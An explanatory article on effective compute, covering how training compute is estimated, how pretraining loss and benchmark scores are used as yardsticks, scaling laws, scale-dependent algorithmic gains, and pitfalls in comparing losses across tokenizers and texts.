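# Effective compute measured by pretraining loss and by benchmark performance

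## Training compute, pretraining loss and benchmarks

Effective compute measures how advanced an AI model is by estimating roughly how much computation a fixed reference recipe would have needed to train an equally good model. Researchers use it to compare models built in different ways and to estimate how fast the field is moving, and some AI companies have written it into their safety policies. Whether two models count as equally good depends on the measurement, and two common ones are how well a model predicts text and how many test problems it gets right.

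The models discussed here are large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Given some text, a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. It computes these probabilities using its parameters, usually billions of numbers that are adjusted during training.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. (Chip makers quote FLOP per second, a speed. Training compute is a total.)

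For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, two numbers give a good estimate: the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for that research group's database of AI models, sets out the counting. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, or 2N. Training then works backwards through the same calculation to find how each parameter should change, and this backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, so another 4N. Over D tokens the total is

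C ≈ 6ND

Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained in 2022, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), so its training compute was about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. If a developer runs through the same data twice, every token counts twice. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, N is the number of parameters active for each token.

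Developers of leading models often keep N and D secret, but Epoch AI can instead estimate training compute from the hardware used and how long it ran. OpenAI reported that training iGPT-L, a version of its early image model ImageGPT, took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. A V100 peaks at 125 trillion operations per second, and Epoch AI assumed that training achieved 30% of that, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals for compute range from a factor of 3 either way, where the developer has published the details, to a factor of about 31, where the important inputs are informed guesses, as they are for GPT-4.

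Even an exact figure for C doesn't show how effectively the developer used that compute. Two training recipes can use the same number of operations and produce models of very different quality, so comparing models also requires measuring the quality of the results.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining uses most of those tokens. It trains the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Pretraining loss is the average negative log-probability that the base model assigns to each next token in text it did not train on.

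*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the loss calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.1 after "I", "like" a probability of 0.5 after "I really", and "chocolate" a probability of 0.02 after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91, and their average, 2.30, is the loss on this sentence. A better model might give "chocolate" 0.04 and the other words the same probabilities, for a loss of 2.07. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

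Cross-entropy and log-perplexity are other names for the same quantity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. For the sentence above it is e^2.30 ≈ 10, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The loss can also be understood in terms of compression. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, puts this view at the centre of the subject and describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. An ideal code uses few bits for tokens to which the model gave high probability and many for tokens to which it gave low probability, so the loss determines the length of the compressed text. A loss of 2.30 is about 3.3 bits per token.

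Losses per token are hard to compare across models because models split text into tokens differently. A model with longer tokens makes fewer predictions, but each one is harder. Researchers usually correct for this by dividing the total loss on a text by its length in bytes. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports a loss of 0.334 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) per byte for the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a collection of recent text.

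The text must be held out of the training data, because a model can memorise passages it has trained on, and its loss would then no longer measure how well it predicts new text. Researchers ensure this in two main ways. OpenAI used its own private code. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes measuring GPT-4's loss on an internal codebase outside the training set, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes a fixed held-out set from OpenAI's codebase as the basis for the company's recent figures on 13 models. Outsiders can instead use text published after the models were trained. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested models on web pages, code and other material that appeared after all their knowledge cutoffs.

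A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published loss curves for their models. Each company used its own data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights.

### How loss falls as models grow

Loss falls with scale in a regular way. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, the team behind Chinchilla, fitted this formula to more than 400 models:

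L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) start from the same law in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* and explain its terms. L is the loss per token. A/N^α is the part due to the model's finite size, which shrinks as parameters increase. B/D^β is the part due to the finite amount of training data. E is the irreducible loss, which no model could get below on that text because text is partly unpredictable. Many words could follow "I really like", for example, and even a perfect predictor could only assign each one its correct probability. The reducible loss is L − E.

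Hoffmann's team estimated A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. For Chinchilla, the size term is about 0.08 and the data term is about 0.16, so its reducible loss is about 0.25 nats per token.

A developer with a fixed budget C has to divide it, since a larger model leaves fewer tokens to train on. The best division follows from the formula. Replace D by C/(6N), so that the loss depends on N alone, and find the N at which the loss stops falling and starts to rise. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives the answer as

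N = G × (C/6)^a and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^b

where a = β/(α+β) ≈ 0.45, b = α/(α+β) ≈ 0.55, and G is a constant that depends on A, B, α and β. Putting these values back into the formula for L makes the size term and the data term shrink at the same rate as C grows, and the whole law collapses into a relation between loss and compute:

L − E = K/C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α+β)

K is another constant. The reducible loss of a compute-optimal model falls as a power of its training compute. With the estimates above, γ is about 0.15, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute.

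OpenAI used a law of this form to predict GPT-4's final loss. It fitted a curve with an irreducible term to the losses of smaller models trained by the same method, some with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and extrapolated. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, and the final loss was close to it.

The fitted constants are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Hoffmann's estimates imply that the best model for Chinchilla's training budget would be roughly half Chinchilla's size, with far more data per parameter than the 20 or so tokens that the same team settled on. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law in 2024, and *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) notes that their values for a and b both equal 0.5 within the statistical error. Parameters and data should then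 each grow as the square root of compute, which fits the 20-token rule much better. That rule minimises only the loss for a given training budget. Many developers accept a somewhat higher loss for the same compute by training a smaller model on more data, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards.

E is even harder to determine, because researchers can't observe it and have to infer it from how the curve flattens. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* estimates that E is 0.317 nats per byte for the recent text on which DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model had a loss of 0.334. By that estimate, only about 5% of the model's loss is reducible. Lowering E by 0.01 would increase the reducible part by about 60%, so for strong models any calculation that uses L − E is very sensitive to the choice of E.

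### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right. Benchmarks cover school mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and many other subjects, and they come closer than loss does to measuring what users care about.

Benchmark scores have a floor and a ceiling. On questions with four options, a model that guesses at random gets about 25%, so a score of 40% is only a fifth of the way from guessing to perfection. The floor is close to zero when the model has to write out an answer or a working program. The ceiling is 100%, or somewhat lower if the answer key contains mistakes.

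Benchmarks distinguish poorly between models that score near the floor or the ceiling. On 200 four-option questions, a guesser's score typically varies by about three percentage points through luck, enough to hide a small real ability. Two models that answer every question correctly get the same score, even if one could solve much harder problems. For this reason, Epoch AI relates benchmark scores to training compute using S-shaped curves, which are flat near the floor, steep in the middle and flat again near the ceiling. The flattening near the ceiling is called saturation. A five-point gain can therefore reflect a small increase in compute on the steep part of the curve and a very large one near the ceiling.

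Combining tests of different difficulty widens the range of ability they can measure. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, with scores that are not capped at 100. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index.

### Base models and finished models

Pretraining loss and benchmark scores usually describe a model at different stages of training. The loss is measured on the base model, which can continue a text but has had little training in following instructions or working through problems. Benchmark scores are usually measured after post-training, when developers have fine-tuned the model on examples of good answers and applied reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that received a high reward. For mathematics or programming, a program can assign the reward by checking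 the answer or running the code.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, lists solving science problems and writing code among the things that models learn from reinforcement learning, and notes that this stage does not affect pretraining loss. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge. Benchmark scores for released models reflect both stages, so two developers could start from the same base model, with the same pretraining loss, and finish with products that score very differently.

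Because of differences in post-training, a model with a worse pretraining loss can score higher on benchmarks. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's figures for two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-4.5 has the lower (better) pretraining loss, at about 0.876 compared with 0.902 for o3. But o3, which had much heavier reinforcement learning, scores 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, while GPT-4.5 scores 137.

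## What effective compute means and which choices it leaves open

Effective compute turns a loss or a score into an amount of training compute. The conversion starts from a yardstick, the measurement on which two models have to match to count as equally good, such as the loss on a particular text or the score on a particular benchmark. Researchers then train a reference family, several models of different sizes that all follow one fixed recipe, and fit a curve to their results. Call this reference curve g, so that g(C) is the result the recipe reaches with training compute C. If another model m gets the result Y(m), its implied compute is

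C*(m) = g⁻¹(Y(m))

where g⁻¹ means reading the curve backwards, from a result to the compute that produces it. Dividing by C(m), the compute that actually went into m, gives the compute-equivalent gain:

gain(m) = C*(m) / C(m)

Suppose the reference recipe reaches a loss of 2.0 with 10^23 FLOP and 1.9 with 10^24. A new model reaches 1.9 with 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Its implied compute is 10^24 FLOP and its gain is 5, because the reference recipe would have needed five times as much compute to reach that loss.

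Implied compute becomes effective compute when people treat it as a general measure of how advanced a model is. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives the usual definition, efficiency gain times training compute. The two quantities are equal, since C(m) cancels, but only if the gain and the training compute are for the same model. Measuring a gain on small models and multiplying it by the compute of a large one avoids expensive training runs, but the result can be badly wrong.

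### The yardstick and the reference recipe

Whether GPT-4.5 or o3 has the higher implied compute depends on the measure. GPT-4.5 has the better pretraining loss, so it ranks higher on any reference curve where loss falls with compute. o3 ranks higher on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Implied compute also depends on the text used to measure loss. A reference family trained mostly on web pages will predict computer code poorly, so a model trained on a lot of code will have a much higher implied compute on code than on news articles.

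The reference recipe covers everything about training except the amount of compute: the architecture, the training data, the split between parameters and tokens, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters), and dozens of smaller settings, which can matter a lot. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used an LSTM (long short-term memory network) as its baseline. LSTMs were the standard language models before the transformer, the architecture that nearly all current models use. Earlier work on LSTMs recommended dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it can't memorise the data. A small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with the recommended settings and 5.9 without dropout, presumably because there was so much web text that memorising was not a danger. Keeping the recommended settings would have made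 every later model look more advanced by comparison.

### Scale and direction

Take an old recipe and a new one with the same irreducible loss. Their reducible losses are equal at 10^20 FLOP, and as compute grows the old recipe's falls as C^(−0.05) and the new recipe's as C^(−0.06). The old recipe is the reference. To match a new-recipe model that used compute C, it needs the C* for which

(C*/10^20)^0.05 = (C/10^20)^0.06

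This gives C* = 10^20 × (C/10^20)^1.2, so the gain is (C/10^20)^0.2. The gain is about 2.5 at 10^22 FLOP and 10 at 10^25, even though the recipe is the same. Applying the smaller model's gain of 2.5 to the larger model would give an effective compute of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the correct 10^26. At 10^18 FLOP the gain is only 0.4, so the new recipe is worse at that scale, and a researcher who tested it only there would probably discard it.

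The comparison can also start from the old recipe. If the old recipe uses 10^25 FLOP, the new one needs about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to match it, a reduction by a factor of 6.8 instead of 10.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain if the new recipe gets this compute | Gain if the old recipe gets this compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 10^20 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^22 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 10^25 | 10 | 6.8 |

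Both figures for 10^25 FLOP are correct, but they compare the recipes at different losses. The factor of 10 applies at the loss the new recipe reaches with that budget, and the factor of 6.8 applies at the somewhat higher loss the old recipe reaches with it. The gain is larger at the lower loss because the horizontal distance between the curves widens as loss falls.

A single number describes the gain when the two curves, plotted against the logarithm of compute, are a constant horizontal distance apart. That is, there is a constant k such that g_new(C) = g_old(kC) for every C. Switching to the new recipe is then like having k times the budget at any scale, and the gain is k in both directions. For power laws like these, a constant distance requires the same exponent and the same irreducible loss.

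The choice of reference also matters little when the curves are parallel. Switching to another parallel recipe multiplies every model's implied compute by the same constant, so the ratios between models stay the same. When the slopes differ, switching changes those ratios, so the growth rate of effective compute depends on the reference. In the example, a developer who uses the new recipe and increases compute tenfold raises implied compute tenfold on the new recipe's curve, but about 16-fold on the old one's.

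### How far real recipes are from parallel

Researchers had noticed before 2025 that the gap between LSTMs and transformers widens with size. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones and stopped benefiting from extra context after roughly 100 tokens. However, the team plotted loss against parameter count, which doesn't directly give a compute-equivalent gain.

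Gundlach and colleagues measured how much more compute an LSTM needs than a transformer to reach the same loss. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million on the same web text with the same tokenizer, and tuned the learning rate (the size of each parameter adjustment) separately for each architecture. They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute. The exponent was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the curves are far from parallel. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extending the curves to the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a ratio of about 77.

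To measure the gain from changes to the transformer since 2017, the team also built a "retro" transformer with older versions of four components, including the activation function and the way the model encodes each token's position. Its exponent was 0.089, close enough to the modern transformer's that they treated the gain as constant across scales, at 1.33 times. But when the four components were switched one at a time in a 3.6-million-parameter transformer, the product of the separate gains was 3.55. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. The team suspects that the components of a modern recipe work well together, so putting one old component into it does more harm than that component did in its original model. If so, even a component's gain at a fixed scale depends on the rest of the recipe.

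The second big source of growing gains is a change in how developers divide compute between parameters and training tokens, with no change to the architecture. Kaplan's 2020 paper recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would use about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the tokens. The Chinchilla team later found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues put both rules into the Chinchilla loss formula and calculated how much compute the older rule wastes. The rules are almost equally good around 10^20 FLOP, but the older one needs 3.7 times as much compute at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and about 7 times as much at 10^23. This result depends on whether developers followed these rules, which is unclear for many models.

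Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the gains to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable 2023 model. Moving from the LSTM to a transformer that follows Kaplan's rule gives a 352-fold gain, correcting the rule gives another factor of 3.7, and everything else gives 2.6, including a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models that they took from other studies. The total is about 3,360, compared with the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. The first two changes, whose gains grow with compute, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

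The multiplier also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. By the published fits, an LSTM would need roughly 1,400 times as much compute to match a retro transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. If the LSTM is instead trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a 2023-sized budget, the transformer matches it with roughly 230 times less. The team's own figure for this step, 352 × 3.7 or about 1,300, is close to the first multiplier. Using it for the second comparison would overstate the transformer's advantage by a factor of almost six.

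The largest experiments used around 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 total relies on extending two straight lines across five orders of magnitude. The Epoch AI essay calls an earlier version of this extrapolation heroic and notes that the relationship between gains and scale might itself change with scale. In the paper's own sensitivity test, keeping the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP and changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860. The LSTM's slope may also be too shallow, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs.

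The finding that the gain grows within the tested range is much better supported. According to the paper's survey of earlier work, Droppo and Elibol (2021) also found steeper curves for transformers than for LSTMs in speech models. Other studies changed the architecture or the optimizer and saw little change in slope. Most improvements may well leave the slope nearly unchanged, with a few large exceptions.

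Those few exceptions make rates of progress depend heavily on the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers with steadily growing compute. The models' compute-equivalent gain rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2 when measured against dense transformers. This second result assumes that the mixture-of-experts gain is constant, and other experiments suggest that it grows with compute too. Even so, a series of models can keep improving relative to an obsolete recipe without improving relative to a current one.

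The size of the gain also depends on whether compute is held fixed. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper. In those figures, the gain reached 21,400 between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but the same improvements give a gain of 155 with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. Some gains shrink with scale. The Forethought article cites work finding that filtering training data helps at small compute budgets, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter.

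### Updating the reference

An obvious remedy is to replace the reference often. Davidson (2026) argues for this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, which discusses a scenario where AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors very quickly while the supply of computing hardware stays almost fixed. Whether that could happen depends partly on how fast recipes improve at constant compute. Past estimates of that rate come from a period when compute was growing fast, so gains that grow with compute inflate them. Davidson accepts this but thinks the inflation is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, against recent recipes.

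Davidson illustrates the problem with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model would take 10^26 FLOP on the 2025 curve, about 3.3 times the compute it used, so the gain is about 3.3. To find the gain at constant compute, the company should instead run the 2026 recipe with 10^25 FLOP and use the 2025 curve to find how much compute would match that smaller model. If it would take 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain is 2.5.

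The two-recipe example above supports this argument. Suppose a developer switches to the new recipe at 10^22 FLOP, where the gain is 2.5. If the developer measures the gain only after compute has grown a thousandfold, the result is 10, four times the correct value. If compute has tripled, the result is 3.1, which is 25% too high, and if compute has grown by a third, the result is about 6% too high. Once the new recipe becomes the reference, its growing lead over the old one no longer affects the calculation. Even with the slopes that Gundlach and colleagues measured for LSTMs and early transformers, a tripling of compute inflates the gain by a factor of only about 1.4.

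Small errors could still add up if each new recipe were a little steeper than the last, but measuring more often reduces the total. If a developer measures four times a year instead of once, each interval contains about a quarter of the year's change in slope and a quarter of its growth in log compute. The error per interval falls to about a sixteenth, so the four errors add up to about a quarter of the original. Yearly measurement can leave a larger error. In Davidson's example, using 3.3 instead of 2.5 overstates the growth rate of efficiency by about 30%, which matters in a model where the outcome depends on whether a number is above or below a threshold.

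Nobody outside the companies can check how often they measure or how steep their curves are. Davidson is guessing about this and asks them to publish the data. However often they measure, a bias remains, because an improvement that only helps at 10^25 FLOP would have gone unnoticed if compute had stayed at 10^22. Forethought argues that larger budgets make such improvements easier to find, because their advantage becomes too big to miss. Similarly, a University of Chicago team concluded from a review of past research, in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Frequent measurement can therefore show how much recipes improved at the scales developers were using, but not how much they would have improved if those scales had never grown.

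Effective compute also loses its original meaning when the reference is updated frequently. In the two-recipe example, a developer who updates the reference at 10^22 FLOP and then continues to 10^25 has a cumulative gain of 2.5, and so reports an effective compute of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This is neither the 10^26 FLOP that the old recipe would need to match that model nor the 10^25 FLOP that the new recipe needs.

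### When no amount of compute is enough

The inverse g⁻¹ exists only for results the reference recipe can reach. If the recipe's curve levels off before reaching the new model's result, implied compute is undefined. Gundlach and colleagues note that people informally describe this case as needing infinite compute.

A shortage of data can prevent the reference recipe from ever matching a new model's loss. Under the Chinchilla loss formula, if the recipe may use only 1.4 trillion tokens, each once, the data term cannot fall below about 0.163 nats per token, and a bigger model can reduce only the size term. Reaching a reducible loss of 0.17 would then take about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, and reaching 0.165 would take about 4 × 10^28. No model, however large, would reach 0.16. A tiny improvement in the new model's loss can therefore change its implied compute from very large to undefined.

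An infinite value means that the reference can't measure the new model, not that the model is infinitely better. Very large finite values just before the limit are almost as suspect, because they depend on exactly where the fitted curve levels off, which is hard to estimate. It is safer to report, as a lower bound, the largest compute at which there is good reason to trust the reference curve. Researchers could also switch to a newer recipe that reaches the result, but they would then have to recalculate every older model's implied compute on the new scale.

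## Matching on pretraining loss

With pretraining loss as the yardstick, two models count as equal when they predict the same held-out text equally well. If the reference recipe follows the law L − E = K/C^γ, reading the curve backwards gives a model with loss L an implied compute of

C* = (K/(L − E))^(1/γ)

The compute-equivalent gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured were all of this kind.

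### The case for loss

Loss reflects improvements that a test score misses. Suppose the answer to a question is a single token, and a new model gives it a probability of 10% where the old one gave 1%, but still gives a wrong answer a higher probability. The score on that question stays at zero, while the loss on the token falls by ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. A text of a million tokens also provides a million continuous measurements, compared with 200 right-or-wrong results from a 200-question test, and the average loss changes smoothly as compute grows.

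Loss is also informative for models too small to score above zero on a hard benchmark, so researchers can build a reference curve from cheap training runs. Magic, a company that develops coding models, describes doing this in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). For every proposed change to its training recipe, Magic trains three models spanning a factor of 100 in compute, and it keeps the change if the fitted power law suggests that it will help at large scale.

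Loss doesn't saturate the way a test does. It has a lower limit, E, but by the Chinchilla estimates each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining reducible loss. The absolute differences in loss shrink among strong models, so telling these models apart takes a large text and careful measurement.

Pretraining loss also reflects many skills. To predict the next token of a proof, a court judgment or a program, a model needs some of the knowledge and reasoning that went into writing it. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) offers some evidence that this breadth shows up in benchmark scores. It plots models' average scores against how well they compress text, and a straight line fits the points.

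Finally, loss is available as soon as pretraining ends. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Other ways of testing a base model work badly because its answers depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Magic gives this as its reason for comparing base models by loss.

### Pachocki's argument

Pachocki goes further and treats progress in loss as the key to progress in AI as a whole. Pachocki thinks most modern AI techniques, even those aimed at a particular capability, harness intelligence that comes from one much simpler process, which is training a compressor on a very large body of data. On this view, understanding where AI is going requires tracking how fast the compressors improve. Pachocki wants developers to adopt perplexity as a common metric and use it in shared safety standards.

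*OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarizes the historical part of the argument. Benchmarks for specific skills quickly become less useful as models improve, but perplexity has stayed "informative". GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's measure, and around that level it became productive to use chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. When losses fell below 0.8, OpenAI saw transformative capabilities emerge in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki concludes that perplexity could serve as "a shared benchmark for general intelligence".

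These links between loss and ability were drawn in retrospect. Someone who knew in 2023 that loss would one day fall below 0.8 couldn't have said what such a model would be able to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. So Pachocki's history is much better evidence that loss can rank base models than that a particular loss indicates a particular ability.

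OpenAI's figures also can't be converted into effective compute, because the company plotted loss against date rather than training compute. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against compute, but even that plot would mix many recipes, so it wouldn't be a reference curve.

### Estimating progress from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues used loss to estimate how fast pretraining methods improved in the decade before 2023. Their estimate is now out of date and excludes post-training, but it shows how to do the calculation without training a reference family.

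They gathered results for more than 400 language models, mostly from about 200 papers, and tested 25 of the models themselves. The losses were for the Penn Treebank, a set of *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1989, and for two collections of Wikipedia articles called WikiText. They had the loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data for 231 of the models. They used at most three models from any one paper, so that a paper with many similar models wouldn't dominate the fit.

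To describe progress, they added time to the Chinchilla formula. A newer recipe gets more out of each parameter and each training token, so a model published in year Y performs like an older one with more of both:

N_eff = N × e^(n(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(d(Y − Y₀))

Here Y₀ is a reference year, and n and d are the yearly rates at which methods improve the use of parameters and data. The loss is then

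L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

The preferred version omits the irreducible loss term because the data were too noisy to estimate it well. The team fitted the remaining constants to all the models together, with separate values of A and B for each text. By the usual rule, effective compute is 6 × N_eff × D_eff, which equals actual compute times e^((n+d)(Y − Y₀)). With actual compute fixed, effective compute doubles every ln 2/(n + d) years.

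Suppose that effective parameters double every 24 months and effective data every 12 months. After 24 months, effective parameters have doubled and effective data has quadrupled, so effective compute has grown eightfold. That is three doublings, or one every 8 months.

The compute required to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best-fitting formulas gave a median of 7.8 months and a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

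Compounding makes this uncertainty very large. Over nine years, halving every 8.4 months reduces the required compute by a factor of about 7,400. The ends of the narrower interval give factors of about 190 and 17 million. Ho and colleagues used the pooled estimate to calculate a factor of 22,000 for 2014 to 2023. Actual compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, actual compute accounted for a little under two-thirds of that growth. Ho and colleagues warn that no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold saving.

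The formula also assumes that progress multiplies effective compute by the same factor for every model published in a given year, whatever its scale, so the old and new loss curves have to be parallel. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the exponents change over time, and these fitted about as well, so the data couldn't show whether the assumption holds. The assumption affects the estimate for the transformer. Ho and colleagues found almost the same gain over other architectures at different scales, 6.6-fold for a budget of 10^22 FLOP and 7.2-fold for 10^25. Gundlach and colleagues, who fitted separate exponents, found a 352-fold gain over LSTMs at about 10^22 FLOP.

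Better training data counts as progress here too. A team that removes junk from its training set reaches the same loss with fewer tokens, which has the same effect in the formula as a better algorithm.

### Small changes in loss, large changes in compute

The steepness of the conversion comes from the exponent. Two models on the same reference curve, with losses L₁ and L₂, differ in compute by a factor of

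C₂/C₁ = ((L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E))^(1/γ)

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, γ is about 0.154 and 1/γ is about 6.5. Cutting the reducible loss by 10% is therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by (1/0.9)^6.5, or about 2.

The result also depends on E. Take a fall in loss from 2.00 to 1.95 and keep the exponent fixed:

| Irreducible loss E | Reducible loss before and after | Implied increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
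| 1.69 | 0.31 → 0.26 | 3.1 times |
| 1.75 | 0.25 → 0.20 | 4.3 times |
| 1.80 | 0.20 → 0.15 | 6.5 times |
| 1.85 | 0.15 → 0.10 | 14 times |
| 1.90 | 0.10 → 0.05 | 91 times |

The first row uses the Chinchilla team's own estimate of E. Raising it by 0.11, about 6%, doubles the implied increase in compute.

Holding the exponent fixed exaggerates the effect of the assumed floor if the reference family has models near the losses in question. A researcher who assumes a different floor would refit the exponent to the same models, and the two changes partly cancel. Suppose the reference family has two models, with losses of 2.20 and 2.00, and the second was trained with about 26 times as much compute. A floor of 1.69 with γ = 0.154 and a floor of 1.80 with γ = 0.214 both fit these models exactly. For a new model with a loss of 1.95, the first curve implies 3.1 times the compute of the larger reference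 model and the second implies 3.8 times, which is a tolerable disagreement. At a loss of 1.85, the multiples are about 74 and 650. At 1.80, the second curve gives no finite estimate because the loss equals its floor.

The same trade-off probably explains why Ho and colleagues could leave out the irreducible loss with little reported effect on their doubling times. Without it, all of the loss counts as reducible, and the fitted exponents are much smaller. They found that switching to the transformer cut loss by 4.6%, equivalent to about a sevenfold increase in compute, which implies an exponent of only about 0.02. With the Chinchilla exponent, a 4.6% cut in reducible loss would be equivalent to only a 1.4-fold increase, so an exponent from one fit can't be combined with the irreducible loss from another.

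### When two losses can't be compared

Since a 2.5% fall in loss can stand for a tripling of compute, a small inconsistency in measurement can do the same. Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, found systematic differences in perplexity between tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, and proposed a correction. The usual remedy is to report bits per byte:

bits per byte = loss per token / (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

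Suppose model A has a loss of 0.90 nats per token and its tokens average 3.0 bytes, while model B has a loss of 1.00 nats per token and its tokens average 3.6 bytes. B is the better predictor, even though its loss per token is higher, because its loss is 0.401 bits per byte and A's is 0.433.

In *Paloma*, a benchmark of how well models predict different kinds of text, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) consider this remedy partial and prefer to give every model the same vocabulary. One reason is that a model can often produce the same string from several token sequences. Evaluators normally count the probability of only one of them, so they slightly overstate the loss, by an amount that depends on the tokenizer.

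OpenAI's published curve may have this problem. According to Mowshowitz, the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the curve may not correct for the change. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which usually means longer tokens and a higher loss on each one, so an uncorrected curve would understate the improvement at that point. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape, including the steep fall since early 2026 that Cotra and Denain analyse, is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out text is small.

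The choice of text matters even when every model has the same tokenizer. Paloma covers 546 domains of English text and code, from individual Reddit forums to academic fields and programming languages. Magnusson and colleagues trained six billion-parameter models that differed only in their training data. The models trained only on Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, didn't improve consistently in some domains as they trained on more tokens. A reference curve for one of those domains might not fall steadily enough to invert.

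In the most extreme result, the same model had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another with overlapping content. The second figure is far worse than random guessing, which would give a perplexity of about 50,000, the size of the models' vocabulary. Magnusson and colleagues point to differences in how the collections' makers had processed the text, and warn against using loss on a field's papers to measure how much a model knows about the field. They also found that a small number of very common strings account for most of the loss. A model could therefore get much better at predicting the rare tokens that complete a calculation or name the right gene, and its average loss would barely change.

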